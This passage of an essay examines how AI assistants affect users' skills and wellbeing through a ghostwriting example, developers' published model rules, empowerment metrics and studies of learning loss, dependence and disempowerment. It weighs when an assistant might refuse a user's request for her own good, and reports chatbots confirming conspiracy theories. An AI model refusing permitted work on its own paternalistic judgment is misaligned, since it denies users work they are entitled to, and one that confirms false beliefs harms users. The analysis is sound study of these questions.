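A year of ghostwriting lowers her ability to write alone by 2 points. If fifty pieces contributed equally to that loss, tonight's essay would account for 0.04 points. Suppose missing the deadline would set her back a full point on the same scale, because she would lose the commission and the editor's trust. With $B$ at 0.04 and $C$ at 1, the assistant would have to be more than 96 per cent sure that refusing was best for her, even if being overruled did her no harm. It should write the essay. It could first ask whether she would rather dictate a rough version for it to tidy up, which might take her an hour and would keep more of the work hers. If she says no, it should write the essay without lecturing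 her.

The same reasoning would justify each of the other forty-nine essays, and she loses the 2 points through their combined effect. An assistant that judges every request separately can do serious damage without making a decision that looks wrong. It also has to consider the pattern, but midnight before a deadline is a bad time to raise it. A few days later, it could tell her that it has written eight of her last ten pieces and ask whether this is what she wants.

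If it isn't, she could make a rule for next time. The assistant might refuse to write complete drafts, with two exceptions a year for emergencies, and remind her to start three days early. Over the year, $B$ could then be 2. If $C$ stays at 1 and $A$ is 0 because she made the rule herself, the assistant needs to be only a little more than one third sure that refusing is good for her. A refusal that would have been high-handed on the first night is now acceptable because she consented to it. She should also be able to drop the rule if she changes her mind, perhaps after a day's wait so that she can't cancel it in a moment of panic.

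The answer would differ for other users, such as the biologist who finds her institute's newsletter a chore. The assistant should write the essay for her. If Nadia's essay were for a university course that required students to do their own writing, the assistant would have a reason to decline unrelated to her good, because it would be helping her deceive her examiners.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules

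Two of the largest AI developers have published what they want their assistants to do in such cases. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, on *Claude's Constitution*, a document addressed mainly to Claude and released in January 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as described.

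Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug the programmer's way. This is close to the Millian position, and it makes the user's present preferences the standard for matters within her own life.

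Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user", without being paternalistic. It tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life, rather than adopting a theory of flourishing. In Anthropic's summary of that wisdom, flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and supporting a person's growth shows real care. This implies something like a list of goods and norms for the role of a friend. Anthropic also wants people to come away from Claude "feeling better off", which appeals to felt experience.

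Its rule on dependence is the most relevant to Nadia: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". The standard here is informed preferences. If applied at the end of the year, it would not protect her, because she would then sincerely endorse ghostwriting. But Anthropic adds that someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn to write it, and that the situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities. This distinguishes Nadia the writer from the biologist. The passage leaves open whether her stated wish still counts after the assistant has caused her to lose it.

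OpenAI organises its new Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness the foundation, meaning "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". That is a preference standard, but a broader one than following instructions literally. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the new version with the old and reports that the model should check with a user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. Like Anthropic's rule on reliance, this appeals to informed preferences, but it also specifies a mild response.

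According to Newsroom America, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This comes closest to a standard of developed powers, and would be hard to reconcile with an assistant that left Nadia unable to write without its help. But Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, which suggests that users can ask for something else. That would respect Nadia's authority tonight but protect her less over the year.

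Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may interpret her request using priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. This gives her earlier preferences some influence without binding her to them, and it would work well for Nadia. An assistant could begin by reminding her that she said in January she wanted to write her own pieces, and asking whether she still does.

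On the night of the deadline, both sets of rules would probably have the assistant write the essay after asking at most one question. They differ more in how they reach that response. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting strict rules, and concedes that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Thezvi describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. A reviewer can check a rule more easily than a judgement, but a rule about single requests is more likely to miss a pattern that builds up over fifty of them.

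Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution is yet the negotiated standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its limits, although Infobae reports that the company has invited the public to comment on the values and trade-offs. Anthropic treats its own constitution as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be.

### The developer's interest in continued use

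The companies that write these rules also earn more when people keep using their products. Anthropic states in the constitution that Claude is "central to Anthropic's commercial success", and that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not from compulsion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that even developers with public-spirited missions face market pressure because they have to raise capital. After the assistant has ghostwritten for her for a year, Nadia can hardly write without it, so she is less likely to cancel than if it had coached her to write on her own.

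This interest affects which responses a company finds easy to justify. Refusing Nadia may send her to a competitor, and encouraging her to write alone may reduce her use of the product. A company can present doing whatever she asks as respect for her autonomy when it is also the most profitable course. It might just as quickly conclude that daily conversations with its assistant are good for lonely people. A reviewer should ask for stronger evidence whenever a response that supposedly serves the user also increases her use of the product.

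The company that trains the model often isn't the one that sells the service. Anthropic calls businesses that build on Claude "operators" and lets them restrict Claude to their core use, within limits that protect some user entitlements. If a ghostwriting firm told Claude to write essays and not to teach, Claude would probably comply because the instruction has a plausible business reason, and Nadia might never learn that the model could have coached her.

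## Measuring whether people's powers and lives improve

A company that claims its assistant is good for Nadia should be able to show it. The company already knows how often she comes back and how many replies she gives a thumbs-up, but if the assistant ghostwrites for her for a year, both figures could rise while her own writing gets worse. The designer needs to measure what she can do and how her life is going, and to know how each measure can mislead.

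### Empowerment

Some AI researchers measure an agent's control over the world by how many distinct outcomes it can reliably bring about. They call this empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, defined it as the greatest influence that an agent's actions can have on what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),\qquad I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

Here $A$ is what a person does, $S'$ is the situation that results, and $p(a)$ is the probability that she takes each action open to her. $H(S')$ is high when many different situations could result. $H(S'\mid A)$ is high when the result is hard to predict even when we know what she did. The difference, $I(A;S')$, is called mutual information and is usually measured in bits. The maximum is the value she would reach by making the fullest use of her options, whether or not she really does.

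If a person can produce $n$ distinct outcomes and always gets the one she aims at, her empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose Nadia can write four kinds of text alone at the start of the year, which gives 2 bits. If the assistant ghostwrites for her, the number she can write alone falls to two (1 bit), and if it coaches her, the number rises to eight (3 bits). In either case, she can produce sixteen kinds (4 bits) with the assistant's help.

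| Nadia | Alone | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 kinds, 2 bits | 16 kinds, 4 bits | 2 bits |
| After ghostwriting | 2 kinds, 1 bit | 16 kinds, 4 bits | 3 bits |
| After coaching | 8 kinds, 3 bits | 16 kinds, 4 bits | 1 bit |
| After plain help | 4 kinds, 2 bits | 16 kinds, 4 bits | 2 bits |

A designer who measures Nadia only while she has the assistant gets 4 bits for each of the three policies and concludes that they are equally good for her. Using the last column to measure how much the assistant contributes would be even worse, since that figure rises to 3 bits after ghostwriting only because she can do less without help.

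Empowerment depends on reliability as well as variety. Suppose Nadia can write either a comic piece or a serious one, but readers mistake one for the other 11 per cent of the time. Her empowerment is then about half a bit instead of one. This reduction makes sense, because a writer who can't control how her jokes come across has less command of comedy.

The result also depends on what the designer counts as a distinct outcome. If he counts long and short reviews as different kinds of text, Nadia's score rises even though she has learned nothing. The formula has no term for what the outcomes are worth, so four kinds of advertising slogan score as high as a letter, a story, an essay and a poem.

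Having more options differs from having developed powers. A subscription can let Nadia produce twelve more kinds of text after one afternoon, and the company can take those options away just as quickly. She acquires a developed power through practice and can use it herself. On the Aristotelian view, using it is also part of living well, whereas her empowerment stays the same even if she never writes again. Unaided empowerment is still useful as a warning, because a large fall in what someone can do alone usually warrants a closer look.

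### Assistants trained to increase empowerment

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues used the idea to train an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then write too much, making decisions the programmer wanted to make. The researchers wanted theirs to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

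They used a variant called effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's next step, chosen as she normally chooses, affects the text that follows. If anyone could predict what she will type next, typing it gives her little influence. So the assistant should write the predictable part for her. The researchers took finished programs, cut each one at a random point and asked a language model how probable the real continuation was. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation that was still probable enough:

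$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\ -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid \text{text so far})<\eta\,\}$$

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, $\hat\pi$ is the probability the model gives them, and $\eta$ is a limit the researchers set. In their study with people, $\eta$ was 4, so a suggestion could continue as long as its probability stayed above 1 in 16. The training didn't require anyone to rate answers. Another language model, standing in for a human programmer, wrote the programs, which were solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

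In a test with a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over assistants trained on the same kind of code without the stopping rule. The researchers then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes each with the empowering assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent against 6.2 per cent) and deleted less of what they had accepted.

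This is a real improvement in how the assistant behaves, and it is encouraging that people liked an assistant that did less. But the participants didn't work alone again at the end, so the study can't show whether either assistant affected their skill. Ellis and colleagues also score assistants in the simulation by a "discounted pass rate", which treats the programmer's effort as a cost:

$$\text{score}=\gamma^{\,\alpha\cdot\text{tokens read}+\beta\cdot\text{tokens written}}\quad\text{if the program works, and 0 if it doesn't}$$

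The score uses $\gamma$ = 0.999, $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, so each token the programmer writes lowers it about five times as much as each token she reads. If she writes 200 tokens of a working program and reads 100, the score is about 0.90. If she writes nothing and reads all 300, it is about 0.97. This scoring makes sense for someone who wants the program finished, but every exercise that a coach sets Nadia would lower her score.

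The stopping rule has a similar drawback for learners. A sentence that an expert finds obvious may be the one a beginner needs to practise. The researchers expect their method to work for writing assistants too. An assistant that finished every predictable sentence might leave Nadia all the interesting decisions but give her less practice with the ordinary sentences she hasn't yet mastered.

### Skill tests without the assistant

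The direct way to find out whether people have learned something is to test them without the assistant. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

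Some classes practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The control classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Pupils had been assigned to classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, gives the scores behind these percentages. The control group averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 14 points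 and lowered exam scores by about 5.

The pupils misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those who had used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. The chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but not in the exam. A school that looked only at the practice scores and the pupils' opinions would have concluded that both chatbots were a success.

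The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the loss. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", but exam scores in the GPT Base classes were hardly any worse on topics where it made more errors of logic. Arithmetic errors may have done slight harm. The researchers concluded that the main problem was pupils getting answers without working through the exercises. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve it, and might make it worse by giving pupils less reason to check the answers.

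Designers who hope to sell coaching should also worry about GPT Tutor's results. The tutor avoided the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The rise in Nadia's ability from 4 to 7 with coaching is an assumption of the example, and the designer of a real coaching assistant would have to show that it improves users' ability.

Some evidence suggests that such gains are possible. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. The title overstates the result, because finding no significant difference between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help does not show that they are equal. The comparison with no help was also an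 easier test than the one in Turkey, where the control group had books and notes. Together, the two studies suggest that well-designed AI help is better than no help, but they do not establish whether it is better than the ordinary alternatives.

Adults learning at work show a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without AI help. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the unassisted group had made and fixed more errors during the tasks.

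Shen and Tamkin call their result a 17 per cent reduction, the same figure as in the Turkish study, but the programmers' loss was larger. The Turkish pupils scored 17 per cent below the control group's average, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores normally vary). The programmers lost about 15 per cent of all the points available, or 0.74 standard deviations. Their study had only 26 people in each group, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

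How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
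| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts used the assistant more or less as a coach, while those who had it write everything used it as a ghostwriter. But they chose these patterns themselves, so the scores may reflect who was keener to learn. A designer could test this by randomly assigning people to versions of the assistant that encourage one pattern or the other.

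The programmers judged their own learning more accurately than the pupils did. Those without AI correctly reported learning more. Enjoyment was high both with and without AI, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in learning.

Both experiments tested people within about an hour of practice, so they can't show what happens over a year, when people might learn to use the assistant more wisely or might depend on it more. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods but make causes harder to identify. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people practise at an elite level, found that cohorts of users differed in practice style in a way that fits AI-assisted practice. It notes that the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the difference, and cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that using AI while learning can reduce later unaided performance.

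### Loneliness and dependence

Designers have to measure loneliness by asking people rather than by setting an exam, and the answers are hard to interpret without a comparison group. If a company finds that its heaviest users are the loneliest, the chatbot may be making them lonely, or lonely people may be turning to it for companionship. The 28-day study with OpenAI had no group that went without a chatbot, but the Replika trial had one.

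The questionnaire's designer should ask how lonely people feel and separately record how often they see or call others. Someone may feel less lonely because a chatbot comforts her each night, but also see her friends less often. A hedonist would count the reduced loneliness as an improvement, while anyone who values friendship in itself would also want to know that she sees her friends less.

Dependence is easier to define, as difficulty functioning when the assistant isn't available, but people don't always report it. Nadia might go a year without mentioning that she can no longer write alone, because she always has the assistant. Researchers who look for dependence in conversations mainly find people who talk about it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found 3,850 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in which the user showed moderate or severe dependence.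 Some asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter had no working support from other people, because they had lost it, rejected it or never had it. That is a reason for concern, though the conversations don't show whether the chatbot contributed to their isolation or was just the only support they had left.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, mainly looked for something broader than dependence. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. Because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential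 for disempowerment, for example when a user asks the chatbot to decide whether her partner is abusive and accepts its verdict.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential was found in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

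In a smaller number of conversations, users showed signs that they had been harmed. Some sent romantic messages that the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of these users kept believing them. The researchers think they missed many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

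In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted false beliefs. The rate was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because they often expressed regret. Ratings are therefore a poor warning of harm when the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

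This finding is limited because people rate only a few of their conversations, and a conversation with the potential to harm may have done no harm. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They admit that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which isn't always bad, since a patient is often right to defer to a good doctor.

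Ratings are also hard to compare over time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose. The chatbot or its users may have changed. But as models improve, users also have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other problems make up more of the feedback even if they haven't become more common.

Nadia would probably not appear in these figures, because the study examines one conversation at a time and each of her fifty requests for an essay looks like ordinary help with a task. Sharma and colleagues also count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The rule is reasonable for the biologist's newsletter but less clearly so for a writer, who may work out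 what she thinks by writing.

A measure that compares people's actions with their current values has the same weakness as judging by their final preferences. By the end of the year, Nadia values a steady flow of finished pieces and her actions fit that value perfectly, so the measure would show no problem.

### Benchmarks for flourishing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, most benchmarks used in alignment research are designed to detect failures. One tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another covers 510 harmful behaviours. A model could do well on all such benchmarks without helping anyone live better.

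*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether an assistant supports its users' agency. Its "Encourage Learning" section presents a simulated user, typically a student, who asks about a subject such as statistics and wants guidance without being told the answer. A model does well if it gives useful background and support but leaves the last step to the student. *HumanAgencyBench* connects learning with empowerment because learning generally increases a person's ability to shape what happens to her.

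The test is quick and inexpensive enough for a developer to run on every new version of a model and catch one that has started giving complete answers. But it grades text and doesn't measure whether a real student learns. GPT Tutor was designed to give the kind of help this test rewards, and pupils who used it did no better in their exam than pupils with textbooks. The simulated user also asks for guidance, while Nadia, at eleven at night, asks for a finished essay. The test can't show whether a model would still take into account that she wanted to learn.

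Sharma and colleagues ran a second kind of test to see whether training would discourage disempowering answers. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would like and supplies the reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to be told what to do, designed to draw out disempowering answers, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how many were disempowering, although the developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Because the prompts were designed to cause trouble, the result doesn't show how often disempowering answers occur in real use, but it suggests that training on general approval won't get rid of them.

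In both tests, the grader has to decide in advance what counts as a good answer. An answer that withholds the solution is good for Nadia, the writer, but a nuisance to the biologist. The grader can mark it correctly only if the prompt says which of them is asking, and in real conversations people often don't say. A company that trained its model to score well on these tests could end up with a model that turns every request into a lesson. Companies can reasonably use benchmarks to reject bad versions before release, and then study how the remaining versions affect people.

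### A measurement plan

Suppose the designer recruits several hundred people who want to become better writers and randomly assigns each of them to ghostwriting, coaching, plain help or no assistant for a year. At the start, he also asks them what they hope to gain and which abilities they want to keep. The table lists what he should measure.

| What to measure | How | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
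| Unaided ability | A supervised piece of writing at the start, every three months and after the assistant has gone | It may test a skill that the person has good reason to give up |
| Work done with the assistant | The quality of pieces that she would normally publish | It can improve while her own ability declines |
| Wellbeing | Short questions about how she feels, how satisfied she is, and her health and friendships | She may have lowered her expectations |
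| Endorsement | Ask before, during and after the year whether she approves of how she is changing | The assistant may have produced the approval |
| Use of time | Evenings with friends, hours of writing, what she does with time saved | More free time may not be time well spent |

The designer has to supervise the unaided test. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did, even after a warning. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record people's screens. The markers shouldn't know which assistant a writer had, and the topics should be new so nobody can prepare an answer. Someone who normally dictates because of a disability should dictate in the test too, since the test is meant to measure what she can do without the assistant's ideas and sentences.

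By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations. That is about 30 people per group for an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, and 400 for one as small as the loss in the Turkish school. A study that assigns whole classes needs more. A company that tests 30 writers and finds no significant loss has not shown that its product is safe for their skills, because a test that small can easily miss a small loss.

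Wellbeing scores can change because people's standards change. If coaching makes Nadia more critical, she may rate her own work lower in December than in January even though it has improved. The designer can check for this by asking her to rate the same three sample pages both times. If her ratings of those pages fall by two points but her rating of her own work falls by only one, her work has probably improved.

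Asking people what they want can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran conclude from research on how people answer such questions that measuring a preference is itself an intervention. If someone asks Nadia every month whether she still cares about writing, the question may keep her ambition alive, and the study will then underestimate how much ghostwriting erodes ambition in ordinary users. To check for this, the designer could question a randomly chosen part of each group only at the start and the end, and compare their answers with those of the people he questioned every month.

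He should follow people for at least the full year, and then for several months without the assistant, to see whether any loss of ability lasts. A writer whose ability has fallen to 2 might be back at 4 after three weeks of practice, or might still be at 2 in the spring. To test for dependence in ordinary users, he could pay a random selection of them to stop using the assistant for a month and compare them with users who carried on. Studying people who give it up by choice would be a poor substitute, since they may be the ones who depend on it least.

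Before the results come in, the designer should write down which results would make him change or withdraw the product. Otherwise the company can choose whichever of the five measures turned out well, and usually at least one will. He might decide that ghostwriting has failed if people who wanted to keep their skill lose more than one point on average, or if more than one in twenty lose three points. An outside researcher should hold the data, because a firm that earns money from continued use has an interest in the result.

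The study also has to include people who stopped using the assistant. Suppose 100 writers start coaching with an ability of 4. Forty quit without improving, and the other 60 reach 7. A company that tests only those who stayed will report a gain of 3 points, but the average gain for everyone who started is 1.8. Surveying only current users can similarly make ghostwriting look better than it is. If 70 writers stay and rate it 9, and 30 leave because they feel their writing slipping and would rate it 2, the survey shows 9, but the average for all 100 is 6.9. The Turkish study dealt with a related problem by counting every class in its assigned group, including the few sessions where the laptops didn't arrive.

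Companies should also ask people why they leave. Some will have found the exercises too hard or the price too high. Others will have cancelled because they can now write well enough alone. A company that counts only subscriptions will record these successes as lost customers.
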